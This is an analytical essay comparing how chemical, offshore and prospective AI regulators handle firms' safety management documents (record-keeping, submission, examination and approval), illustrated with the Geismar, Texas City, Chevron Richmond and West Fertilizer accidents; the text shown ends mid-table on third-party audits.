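# Keeping, submitting or approving safety management documents: chemical, offshore and AI regulation compared

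## What can a regulator do with a firm's safety documents?

Companies that process dangerous chemicals, drill for oil at sea or run other operations that could kill many people at once are usually required by law to write down how they keep those operations safe. The documents have various names, including process hazard analysis, risk management plan, safety report and safety case. Laws differ in what happens to them next. In some industries, the firm keeps them on its premises in case an inspector visits. In others, the firm must send a plan to a public agency, the agency must review a report and respond, or the firm may not start work until a regulator approves.

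The documents describe a safety management system, the standing arrangements an organisation uses to find its hazards, control them, check the controls and correct failures. Most of the system consists of people doing things in a certain order, and a change to a valve is a good example.

### A valve change, on paper and in the plant

American plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals fall under Process Safety Management (PSM), a standard that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, issued in 1992. Replacing a worn valve with one that meets the same design specification is a "replacement in kind" and needs no special review. Any other valve change, including adding a valve, must first go through a written procedure. Under *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a section of the Code of Federal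 Regulations, the employer must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any alterations to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who has to authorise it. The employer then trains the workers whose jobs the change affects and updates the drawings and procedures. If the change is large enough to alter the process's recorded safety information, someone must also confirm, before any chemicals go in, that the equipment matches its design and that adequate procedures are in place.

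The employer decides who signs off on a change. OSHA's non-binding guidance suggests that one authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor change, while a complex one may call for a hazard evaluation and approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The employer keeps the paperwork and does not submit it to OSHA.

In 2001 the energy company Williams added valves to two reboilers at its plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The reboilers were heat exchangers that used hot water to boil liquid propane for a distillation column. A pressure relief valve on top of the column had protected both reboilers because nothing blocked the path between them and it. The new valves let operators shut off one reboiler for cleaning while the other ran, but they could also cut the idle reboiler off from its only pressure relief.

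The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, later traced the paperwork in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). Six departments took part in the change review. They opened it on 2 March 2001 and approved it on 6 April, after the plant had started running with the new valves. The reviewers missed the pressure hazard, marked the existing procedures as adequate and decided against a fuller hazard analysis. Managers approved the 21-question start-up form with several important questions unanswered.

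Five years later a hazard analysis team noticed that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. In 2008 an outside engineer warned Williams of the same gap, and the company assumed its existing plan would fix it. In January 2010 its tracking system listed the recommendation as "Complete", but staff had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use. The next team, in 2011, relied on the tracking system without inspecting the equipment, and recorded both reboilers as protected. On 13 June 2013 a supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on the idle reboiler. It exploded about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

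By 2011 Williams had a hazard analysis that would have reassured any outside reader, but it was wrong about something a person standing next to the reboiler could have checked. A close reader could have learned more from the older papers, because an approval dated after start-up and a row of blanks are both signs of a weak system. This is a single case, and the CSB looks only at plants where something has gone wrong, so we cannot use it to estimate how often records stop matching the plant. It does show why a regulator cannot treat a good document as proof of competence, meaning an organisation's ability to identify and control its own hazards and to keep doing so as things change.

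### Why legislators leave the planning to firms

A legislature could try to avoid the problem by writing the technical rule itself, for example by requiring every reboiler to have its own relief valve. The standard account of why it often doesn't is *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Government can prescribe the equipment or method, which works where firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can also prescribe the result, such as a limit on emissions, which works where officials can measure it cheaply.

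Regulators can't prevent major chemical accidents well by requiring a particular result or by prescribing the same measures for every plant. Nobody has a general test for whether chemicals are handled safely, and major accidents are so rare that a dangerous plant can go decades without one. Plants also differ. When the article appeared, the PSM standard covered more than 25,000 facilities, from refineries to wastewater works. American food regulators had observed that even among fruit juice makers, no two processors had the same ingredients, technique and premises.

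The remaining option is to intervene at the planning stage, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The law requires the firm to analyse its hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what fails, but largely leaves the choice of controls to the firm. The advantage is that the people who know the plant make the decisions, though they may not want to make them well. The article includes a small model of when that happens.

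Planning costs a firm *C*, and carrying out the plan gives it a payoff *M*. The firm learns *M* only after planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(*M*). Left alone, it will plan if E(*M*) − *C* > 0 and carry out the plan if *M* > 0. For example, if planning has a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving and otherwise finds nothing worth doing, E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. The law can add an expected penalty for not planning and another for planning without following through. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common situation neither inequality holds, so the regulator has to enforce both planning and follow-through.

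Enforcing only the follow-through can discourage planning. If, in the example, planning also has a 10% chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value of planning falls by $200,000, from $100,000 to minus $100,000, and the firm does better not to plan. A firm that must plan has a similar reason to leave hazards out of the plan, and the easiest to omit are those that only its own experts could find.

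The CSB attributed the failure at Geismar to a weak safety culture, in which people filled in forms to satisfy a requirement. Concealment doesn't explain it, because Williams had a strong commercial reason to lock the second valve. The plant stood idle for 18 months after the explosion, which must have cost Williams far more than the $36,000 in fines that followed OSHA's inspection. A regulator who reads safety documents therefore has to allow for carelessness as well as self-interest.

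The early evidence that management-based regulation works is favourable but thin, and the case for it rests mostly on the weakness of the alternatives. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the PSM standard arrived halfway through that decade, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Their best figures come from meat and poultry plants, where the share of samples with salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the US Department of Agriculture required plants to write hazard plans. On pollution, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the likely results too small or too unreliable for such rules to be the main means of environmental protection.

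### Whether government should approve the plan

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a regulator can require a firm to get its plan approved before acting on it, keep a copy on file, or check the plan later, at an inspection or after an accident. The choice need not depend on the hazard. Canada required fish processors to get their food-safety plans approved in advance and the United States did not, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the Canadian agency's better funding.

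They give no general verdict on early involvement by regulators, but say it helps when firms are likely to treat planning as mere paperwork, and when officials have seen enough plants to act much like free consultants. It becomes too much work when there are many sites and few officials, since officials still need to inspect sites after approving their plans.

Another of their considerations seems to me less settled than the article makes it, and it matters for everything that follows.

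One suggestion is that a regulator may do well to get involved early when nobody can say in advance what an acceptable plan looks like. But officials are also least able to recognise a good plan in those conditions. The US Department of Agriculture had this problem with meat inspection. It had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. With a backlog like that, firms either have to keep their old plans or operate for years under new ones that nobody has evaluated.

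### Four models

The three options omit a fourth model, in which the authority must examine the document and respond, but the firm's right to operate does not depend on formal approval. European chemical law works roughly this way.

In the record-keeping model, which PSM uses, the firm writes its documents, keeps them up to date and shows them to an inspector who asks.

In the submission model, the firm also sends a document to the regulator, and carries on without waiting for a judgement. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used this model in its Risk Management Program since 1996. According to EPA's *When must RMPs be submitted, updated, and corrected?*, a facility must submit its plan by the date on which it first holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. An electronic check then shows whether every required entry has been filled in. As the EPA acknowledges,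 it does not show whether the information is accurate, which only audits and inspections examine. Many plants fall under both American schemes, and OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements* lists many duties that are identical in the two. The schemes are useful to compare because they require much the same safety management system but treat the document differently.

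In the examination model, the firm submits its document, and the regulator must assess it and tell the firm its conclusions. The EU's directive on major accidents, known as Seveso (EU, 2012), requires this for "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances. The operator's safety report must demonstrate, among other things, that a safety management system is in effect and that the operator has identified the major hazards and taken the necessary measures. The authority must reply within "a reasonable period", with no fixed number of days. A separate article requires governments to prohibit the use of a site where the operator's measures are "seriously deficient".

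In the fourth model, the firm may not operate until the regulator has accepted or approved its document. Acceptance means the regulator has found that the document meets the legal test, and the firm stays responsible for safety. Approval means the regulator authorises the document's specific content, which then binds the firm. The best-known setting is offshore oil and gas, where the document is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular operation is acceptably safe.

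| Model | Who sees the document | When | What test it must pass | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping (PSM) | The firm and its workers; an inspector on a visit or on request | After the firm has written it, perhaps years later or after an accident | Compliance with the standard, if an inspector checks | The firm operates; possibly no official has read anything |
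| Submission (EPA Program) | The agency receives every plan | By the time the chemical passes the threshold | Completeness at first; accuracy and adequacy only in a later audit or inspection | The firm operates; silence says nothing about quality |
| Examination (Seveso upper tier) | The competent authority, meaning the public body that enforces the law | For a new site, before construction or operation | The report must demonstrate that the operator has identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures | The authority is failing in its duty to reply; the directive sets no fixed deadline |
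| Acceptance or approval (offshore safety cases) | The regulator | Before operation | Acceptance: the document meets the legal test. Approval: the regulator authorises its specific content | The firm may not operate |

The models differ most in the last column. Under record-keeping and submission, a slow or understaffed regulator does not hold up the firm, and the public carries the risk that nobody has examined the documents. Under acceptance or approval, the firm has to wait for the regulator, so it has a reason to want one with enough competent staff, or else one that reads quickly.

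The comparison bears on which approach yields credible evidence of a firm's competence and which would suit frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The question of what would suit these companies arises because they know far more about their models than any official does, the models change within months, and lawmakers who want safety documents from them have to decide what a regulator should do with the documents.

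## What happens when firms keep the records and wait for inspection?

The PSM standard applies to a plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The employer must produce many safety documents and keep them current, but sends none of them to OSHA.

### What the plant has to write down

The Code of Federal Regulations divides the standard into fourteen elements: employee involvement, process information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, contractors, checks before start-up, equipment maintenance, permits for welding and similar work, changes to the plant, incident investigation, emergency plans, compliance audits and trade secrets.

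The firm first writes a description of its chemicals, technology and equipment. The description covers the safe limits for temperature and pressure, the largest quantity the plant intends to hold, the design of the relief system, and drawings that show how the pipes and instruments connect. A team then uses this information for the process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong and what prevents it. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, at least one employee who knows the process, and someone who knows the method of analysis. It may choose from a list of methods, which range from a checklist to formal techniques for tracing how equipment fails. A team must update the analysis at least every five years and confirm that it still matches the process.

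The standard sets a retention period for some records and leaves it open for others.

| Record | What it has to show | How long the employer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Process hazard analysis and updates | Hazards, earlier incidents, controls, and what follows if the controls fail | Life of the process |
| Response to the team's recommendations | How the employer resolved each one | Life of the process |
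| Incident investigation report | Contributing factors and recommendations | Five years |
| Compliance audit report | Findings of the three-yearly audit | The two most recent reports |
| Hot work permit | Fire precautions before welding or cutting | Until the job is finished |
| Equipment test record | Date, tester, equipment and result | No period stated |
| Training record | Who took part, when, and how the employer checked that they understood | No period stated |

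The employer must also audit itself at least every three years. The audit requires only one person who knows the process, and that person can be an employee. The employer writes up the findings, decides how to respond to each, and documents that it has corrected the deficiencies. It also signs a certificate that it has evaluated its compliance. The certificate doesn't have to state that the employer complies, so an employer whose audit found many violations can still sign truthfully. The employer keeps the certificate in the plant's files with its other records.

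The standard gives employees and their representatives a right to see the hazard analyses and all other information it requires. Until an inspector arrives, no one else outside management has a general right under the standard to read these records.

### When an inspector comes

The Chemical Safety Board staff report *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) lists OSHA's reasons for a visit in order of priority: imminent danger, deaths and catastrophes, complaints, referrals, follow-ups and planned inspections. The order makes sense for an agency responsible for most American workplaces, because a complaint about a trench that may collapse is urgent. But a chemical plant with no accidents or complaints can go many years without a visit.

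OSHA had intended more thorough inspections. In 1992 it told its inspectors that it would enforce the standard mainly through planned visits called Program Quality Verification inspections. The inspector would check whether the plant had each element of the programme, whether those elements complied with the standard, and whether people followed them. The last check required interviews, samples of data and observation in the plant. That check was needed at Geismar, where the files recorded a safeguard on both reboilers but staff had installed it on only one.

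In the ten years before March 2005, federal OSHA made no planned inspection of this kind at any oil refinery. On 23 March 2005, a distillation column at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled, causing an explosion and fire that killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 died in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the unit.

BP had reviewed only one of the nine trailers under its change procedure. The review team attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse, but did not analyse the danger from the process units on either side. The other eight trailers arrived in early 2005 without any review, which an inspector could have discovered that winter by visiting the site and asking for the records. OSHA issued hundreds of citations after the explosion, but according to the CSB's staff, none was for the poor quality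 of the trailer review, because completing a review was enough to satisfy the rule.

### Four years of looking harder

OSHA began a special inspection programme for refineries in June 2007. Its inspectors worked from lists of specific questions, with instructions on which documents to read, whom to interview and what to check on the equipment. Each inspection took about 1,000 hours, roughly 40 times the OSHA average.

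According to OSHA slides, refinery inspections averaged 11.2 citations and about $76,800 in penalties, while inspections in a parallel programme for chemical plants averaged 8.4 citations and $31,600. Before 2007, inspections under the standard had averaged 2.3 citations and $2,950. Refineries may have been in worse condition than the plants inspected earlier, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the chemical plants' averages were also well above the earlier ones. Much of the difference probably came from inspectors spending longer on each inspection and knowing more precisely what to look for.

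OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) reports 348 citations under the PSM standard at 14 refineries, or about 25 each, which was higher than the eventual average. Refineries inspected later may have corrected violations beforehand because they knew a visit was coming, though OSHA may also have counted differently. More than half of the first year's violations concerned just 18 requirements. Inspectors repeatedly found plants that had identified a dangerous defect but had not corrected it promptly.

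OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) describes in more detail what inspectors found. Many refineries could not document the reasons for their relief system designs. Recommendations from hazard analyses were often still open after more than five years, by which time the plant should have updated the whole analysis. A competent reader could have found either problem from the files alone, but other faults were visible only on site. Equipment labels did not match the drawings, operators had to crawl across a pipe rack to reach a bypass valve, and some emergency isolation valves were located where anyone closing them would be in danger.

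The penalties were small for companies of this size. A refinery that expected such an inspection once every four years, and the average penalty each time, could expect to pay about $19,000 a year in penalties. That was about a tenth of the average salary of the refinery staff who dealt with inspectors, according to Chevron's figures. An expected penalty that small would do little to make a reluctant firm plan and follow through, though orders to repair equipment could cost far more than the fine.

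OSHA described the refinery programme as the most effective of its kind in the agency's history, but ended the inspections in 2011, partly because they took so much time and staff. According to a note on OSHA's *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2009), the agency merged the programme into its scheme for chemical plants in January 2017. The standard in force in August 2026 still has fourteen elements and does not require firms to send OSHA a hazard analysis or an audit.

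### The fire at Chevron Richmond

States that run their own workplace safety agencies did not have to adopt the federal refinery programme. California declined, saying that its agency, Cal/OSHA, already had a process safety unit. That unit oversaw nearly 1,700 plants, including 14 refineries.

On 6 August 2012 a 52-inch length of steel pipe burst in the crude oil unit of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. Sulphur compounds in the hot oil had thinned the pipe wall until it gave way. This process, called sulfidation corrosion, occurs at every refinery that handles crude oil.

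Chevron's specialists had written industry papers on this danger and helped draft the industry's guidance. In 2009 they advised the company's refineries to inspect every component of the vulnerable piping, and the pipe that later burst fell in their highest priority class. They repeated the advice in 2010, but the Richmond refinery did not carry it out. The same kind of corrosion had already caused a fire in the same unit in January 2007. After that fire, Chevron told the county's hazardous materials office that it had upgraded the piping to a better metal, when it had replaced only the short section that failed.

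None of these specialists took part in the unit's 2009 hazard analysis. The team examined the line that later burst but did not name corrosion as a possible cause of a leak or rupture. It listed safeguards for the unit, including metals chosen to minimise corrosion, effective maintenance and inspection programmes, and extra thickness in the pipe walls. The team did not test whether any of these worked, although Chevron's own metallurgists doubted whether the inspection programme was effective. Neither the federal nor the Californian standard required such tests, and no regulator had to read or judge the analysis.

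Cal/OSHA made three planned inspections at Richmond between 2006 and the fire, which took 150 hours in total and produced no citations. In November 2011 it investigated a complaint about another part of the refinery that had similar corrosion problems. Workers there told the agency that managers ignored operators' warnings, but it again issued no citations. After the fire it issued 25, with proposed fines of nearly $1 million. Only one concerned the hazard analysis, and it was about the danger from neighbouring units.

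More hours would have helped, but they would not have made the analysis any more likely to violate the rule. The CSB's staff slightly overstated the problem when they concluded that the standard requires only activities, and that a firm complies by completing them, however badly. Federal inspectors cited refineries whose hazard analyses had overlooked particular dangers, such as a control room too close to a process that might explode. Cal/OSHA could arguably have cited Chevron on the same basis for leaving out corrosion. It had a much weaker basis for demanding evidence that the listed safeguards worked, because the standard did not require any.

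### The argument over a safety case

The CSB's staff wanted California to replace this system for its refineries with a safety case regime. A refinery would have to show that it had reduced its risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting further precautions unless their cost is clearly out of proportion to the risk they remove. A technically competent regulator would examine the evidence, have the power to reject it, and inspect the plant against it. The staff thought such a regulator could have challenged Chevron's unproven safeguards in 2009 and demanded better practice as knowledge improved, without waiting for a new rule. The CSB had spent a decade recommending changes to the American standards and had seen no substantive improvement.

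The case rested partly on accident figures. Refineries made up about 1% of the roughly 13,000 facilities in the EPA's Program but had 234 recorded accidents between 2000 and 2010, more than any other industry. These figures establish that refineries needed attention, but they are much weaker evidence for the remedy, because a refinery is far larger and more complicated than most of the other facilities. The staff relied heavily on falling numbers of oil and gas leaks on British and Norwegian offshore platforms as evidence that the alternative worked.

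The Board voted two to one in Richmond on 15 January 2014 to postpone a decision on the proposal. According to Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014), neither Beth Rosenberg nor Mark Griffon, who formed the majority, defended the existing system. Rosenberg told residents that it was not working, but thought the Board had not had time to study the drawbacks of a safety case. Griffon wanted the staff to answer questions about the safety case's effectiveness. John Bresland, a former chairman of the Board, read from a letter by MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found "insufficient objective evidence" that the safety case was superior. Oil industry groups predicted that the proposal would create complexity and uncertainty.

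The United Steelworkers, whose members worked at the refinery, told the CSB that a safety case system needed much more work before California could consider it as a model (Center for Public Integrity, 2014). The union's doubts are harder to dismiss than the predictable opposition from industry.

Griffon's motion also asked for a panel of outside experts to assess the performance data for refineries. The staff replied that the CSB could not afford one, since a similar panel after Texas City had cost BP about $30 million. They visited Britain instead, where they were impressed by how closely inspectors, companies and workers cooperated. Their new figures did not answer Leveson's objection. Offshore leaks in Britain had roughly halved in three years but had begun to rise again. Serious incidents at British refineries had fallen between 2010 and 2012, but those refineries had been writing safety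 reports since before 1990, so the fall does not show what introducing the regime had achieved.

In November 2014 the Board unanimously approved a revised report. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, who had wanted the safety case, still complained that American companies had "a default right to operate" until an accident or some other trouble drew a regulator's attention. In May the staff had proposed that officials review each refinery's report and require improvements before accepting it. The final version asked for competent officials to review the hazard analysis thoroughly, but did not mention acceptance. In effect, the Board had moved from the acceptance model to something close to examination.

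California adopted neither, but its new rule for refineries, which took effect on 1 October 2017, changed what the documents must contain. Refineries now have to review how their equipment can corrode or crack, consider the most effective kinds of control first, look for the root causes of serious incidents, and analyse whether their safeguards work. The 2009 analysis at Richmond would have failed the last requirement and probably the first. Refineries still keep the analysis themselves, and the regulator can ask for it but has no duty to review it.

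The Chemical Safety Board accepted this as an adequate alternative on 28 July 2021. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* gives three reasons: refineries must audit themselves every three years, the regulator can obtain the hazard analysis on request, and it already has the authority to inspect. The last two reasons are weak. Cal/OSHA already had authority to inspect before the fire, and spent 150 hours doing so. Its capacity to inspect may have changed, since the legislature approved a fee on refineries to pay for at least 15 new posts in the process safety unit.

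Under a related set of Californian rules, refineries now report safety indicators to the state every year and the state publishes them, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018). Outsiders can therefore see some measures of a refinery's performance, but not the reasoning the firm used to decide that its pipes were safe.

### What speaks for leaving the records at the plant

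The model is cheap for the government, which matters a lot with so many plants. The standard covered about 25,000 facilities in 2003. Inspecting each of them once, at the refinery programme's rate, would take 25 million hours, or a year's work for about 12,500 people. Any regulator with fewer staff has to choose which plants to inspect, and under this model it can spend its time at those that worry it most without first reviewing documents from all the others.

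The file at the plant also contains more detail than a firm would sensibly send to a regulator, including the serial numbers of equipment and the names of the people who tested it. A summary written for a regulator would probably have left out the late approval and the unanswered questions at Geismar. A team may also write more frankly for its colleagues, though only to a limited extent, because an inspector can demand the analysis and cite the plant for recommendations it never resolved.

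A firm can't claim that the government has endorsed its plan when no official has read it. This protects the public from one kind of false reassurance, but others remain. For example, a refinery that has had three inspections and no citations can use that record to reassure worried neighbours.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a surprise visit can catch a missing lock or a badly placed trailer before anyone tidies up. OSHA inspectors normally arrive without warning, while British inspectors send a refinery a detailed agenda about four weeks ahead so that the right specialists will be there. Surprise matters less as an inspection goes on, and some take 1,000 hours. The refinery programme also lost much of this advantage by telling the industry to expect visits, though the warning was still useful if it led refineries to make repairs before the inspectors came.

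Keeping records for inspection depends on inspectors coming often enough for firms to take the possibility seriously. In the six and a half years before the Richmond refinery fire, Cal/OSHA's planned inspections there averaged about three working days a year.

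## What does submitting a plan to the regulator add?

Congress required both American schemes in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. OSHA's standard protects workers, while the EPA's Program also protects people and the environment outside the facility. The plan each facility sends the EPA is only a summary of how it manages its risks. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention*, the Program covers about 11,500 facilities, including refineries, chemical manufacturers, food factories, farm suppliers and waterworks.

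### From the storage tank to the form

Suppose a chemical factory installs a tank that will hold more chlorine than the EPA's threshold. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the Program, explains that the owner must first work out which of three sets of requirements applies. Program 1 has few requirements and covers processes that have had no accident with effects off site in the past five years, and whose worst possible release would not reach a school, a hospital or any other place the public uses. Program 3 has the most requirements and covers other processes that fall under the PSM standard or belong to certain industries. Program 2 covers the remaining processes, which are often simpler and run by smaller businesses. It leaves out several PSM duties, so a Program 2 site could add a valve without the formal change review that Williams carried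 out at Geismar.

The chlorine tank would normally fall under Program 3, whose prevention requirements the EPA calls "fundamentally identical" to the OSHA standard. But the EPA covers some processes that OSHA exempts, such as remote ones where no employees are present, because there may be homes nearby (*Why are industries exempt under OSHA's PSM subject to RMP?*). For a factory that already complies with the OSHA standard, the main extra work is to study how an accident would affect the area around the site, coordinate with the local emergency services, and write the plan.

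The owner first estimates how far gas from a worst-case release would travel before it thinned to a set concentration. *Risk Management Plan*, a subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the plan to give the amount released, the rate and duration, the weather and terrain assumed, the distance, and the people and natural areas within that distance. The owner may count passive safeguards in this estimate, such as a wall around the tank, but not active ones, such as water sprays. The owner also describes a milder release for each toxic chemical, and may count active safeguards there. About 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less.

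The plan then lists accidents from the past five years that caused deaths, injuries or significant damage. The rest of the plan covers prevention and is mostly dates.

| Subject | What the plant keeps | What a Program 3 plan tells the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The full study and the response to each recommendation | Date and method, major hazards, controls in use, and when the plant expects to finish any changes |
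| Operating procedures | The procedures | Date of the last review |
| Training | Records of who took part and whether they understood | Date of the last review, type of training and type of test |
| Maintenance | Procedures and test results | Date of the last review; date of the latest test and the equipment tested |
| Changes to the plant | The review and sign-off of each change | Date of the latest change that needed a review; date the plant last revised its review procedure |
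| Compliance audit | The report | Date, whether an outsider did it, and when the plant expects to finish any corrections |

An official who reads the plan learns when a team finished its hazard analysis and which method it used, but very little about how it reasoned. A plan for Geismar could have given the correct date of the 2011 analysis without showing that one reboiler had lost its pressure relief. The 2024 amendments also require firms to list certain safety recommendations they declined, for example on floods or power cuts, and to justify the decision. These justifications are among the few arguments in a plan that an official could test, and the EPA proposed in February 2026 to remove the requirement.

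Someone at the firm then certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the information is true, accurate and complete. This certification covers the information on the form, not the safety of the plant. The owner can ask the EPA to treat some entries as confidential business information, but must justify the request. The major hazards and the controls are eligible for this treatment, while accident history and nearly all the dates are not. A firm may therefore be able to withhold from the public the entries that reveal most about its safety.

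The factory's owner files one plan for the whole site through an online system. Once the plan passes an automatic check for missing entries, the owner does not have to wait for anyone to read it.

The owner must submit the whole plan again every five years, or sooner if certain things happen. If a new chemical will be present above the threshold, the owner must update the plan by the day it arrives. The owner has six months to update the plan after a plant change that requires a revised hazard analysis, up to six months to add a serious accident, and one month to correct the emergency contact details. The EPA's information about a changed process can therefore be six months out of date even when the owner complies with the rules.

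### What officials can learn from the plans

Together, the plans form a national register of dangerous sites, which the PSM standard can't produce. The EPA can count accidents by industry and see which facilities have had several. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that opposes the 2026 proposal, reports more than 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths at covered facilities since 2004, and 20,150 people who were injured or sought treatment. If that last figure includes the roughly 15,000 people who sought treatment after the Richmond fire, one accident accounts for about three-quarters of it. The register also depends on firms to report their own accidents. The EPA evidently doubts that they always do, since it has asked whether facilities caught hiding an accident should face extra requirements.

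Officials can use the register to decide which plans to audit. *Other Requirements*, another subpart of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets them choose based on the accident record of the site or its industry, the type and quantity of chemicals on site, how close the site is to the public, or the hazards in the plan. They may also choose at random.

Even the dates in a plan can reveal possible problems to a careful reader. EPA's *Implementation*, an older chapter of guidance, gives the example of a plant that revised its operating procedures in June 2003 but had last reviewed its training in December 2001, so its operators may not have been taught the new procedures. Officials should also notice if a refinery used only a simple checklist to analyse a distillation column, or if a plant that handles flammable chemicals does not list fire among its hazards. They can compare a plant with others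 that use the same chemicals, which an inspector who sees one plant's files at a time cannot easily do.

But a firm that enters plausible dates and the usual hazards for its industry will look more competent than one that honestly reports a long gap between reviews.

If an audit finds a fault, the agency can force the owner to revise the plan. It sends the owner a preliminary determination that lists the changes it wants, its reasons and a timetable. The owner has 90 days to reply, or less if the agency thinks public safety requires it. The owner may agree, or reject a change with reasons and offer a substitute. The agency then issues a final determination, which must explain any change it insists on over the owner's objection. An owner that has not submitted the revised plan 30 days after the timetable ends is breaking the law.

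The plant can keep operating throughout the audit procedure. The procedure concerns the plan, so officials can use it to get a missing hazard listed but not to get a corroded pipe replaced. But auditors have a right to enter the site and read the supporting documents, so an audit can lead to an inspection and then to ordinary enforcement.

### How many plans anyone checked

Neither the Clean Air Act nor the EPA's rules specify how many plans officials must audit each year. According to the guidance, each agency sets its own goal based on its resources.

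The first plans were due in June 1999. In 2009 the EPA's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, found that over 65% of active facilities had never had an on-site inspection or audit. These included more than half of the facilities that the EPA had identified as high-risk. Some must have been visited since, but the figure covers the Program's first ten years. The EPA already had the plans then and could have used them to choose which facilities to visit, but it had too few people to make the visits. The register did at least make it possible to calculate the share of facilities never inspected, which OSHA would struggle to do for plants under PSM.

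### West Fertilizer

The West Fertilizer Company, a fertiliser depot in the small town of West, Texas, had filed a plan. The company stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas that farmers inject into soil and that is on the EPA's list. The worst case in its plan was the release of a tankful of ammonia over ten minutes, and the plan did not list fire or explosion as hazards.

On 17 April 2013 the depot caught fire, and about 20 minutes later the fire detonated some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to help fight the fire, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked houses, a nursing home and a school.

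Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list, so the company had no duty to put it in the plan. Neither the software nor an auditor comparing the plan with the rules would have flagged its absence. The EPA had looked at the company's planning before, and fined it $2,300 in 2006 for failings. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to the state of Texas under a different law, but the office that received the report did not regulate the danger.

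The PSM standard also uses a list of chemicals, so keeping the records on site instead of submitting them would not have helped. But a list does more harm when plans are submitted, because people outside the plant may mistake the plan for a full account of the plant's dangers. For example, a fire chief who read West's plan would have prepared for a gas leak.

President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in August 2013, which led to the EPA's 2017 amendments. The amendments added duties for plants already in the Program but did not add ammonium nitrate to the list. The list is not among the fourteen topics covered by the February 2026 proposal.

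### Who else may read a plan

Local emergency planners are supposed to use the plans. Each plan gives the date the plant last coordinated with them and states whether the plant's own staff would respond to a release or leave it to the fire service. Planning committees that don't meet can make little use of this information. In a 2023 survey cited by the EPA, 2,554 local committees were active and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status.

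The public can read plans too, within limits that have changed repeatedly. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the plans' worst-case scenarios because it feared terrorists would use them to choose targets. Anyone can still read those scenarios on paper in a federal reading room. Each person may see them for up to ten facilities a year anywhere in the country, plus any facility whose worst case could reach their own district. The EPA admits that there are few such rooms and that most are far from the plants. Congress left the rest of the plan unrestricted, but for years the EPA limited access to the whole database.

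In 2017 the EPA decided that facilities must give basic information about their chemicals and accidents to anyone who asked. It repealed this requirement in 2019, saying it had given too little weight to security. It relied on a 2000 Justice Department report, which argued that public facts become more useful to criminals once gathered in one place. In 2024 the EPA restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility. It also opened a website with most of the unrestricted data.

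The EPA's defence of the 2024 rule drew on a study that found 84 deliberate attacks and similar acts at chemical and petrochemical sites. The database behind the study recorded no terrorist attack on a North American process plant since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the most sensitive information was hard to get for much of that time. The benefits of access are also uncertain. The EPA predicted in 2000 that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents, and later reviews found that people who receive information in advance know better what to do in an emergency. But neither the prediction nor the reviews show that letting neighbours read a plant's plan makes the plant safer.

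The 2026 proposal would keep the website but remove its map and let users search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer residents' requests. The EPA says it knows of no new data linking public access to crime. Attackers could still search by county, so removing the map would probably do little for security. The EPA has also asked for comments on closing the website.

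### The argument over outside auditors

The EPA could make up for its shortage of inspectors by having firms hire outside auditors. Plants in Programs 2 and 3 already audit themselves every three years, as plants under PSM do. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) called for firms to choose and pay a third-party auditor after a reportable accident. The EPA has changed its position on this repeatedly since then.

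| Version | What would trigger a third-party audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | One reportable accident | The EPA repealed it in 2019 |
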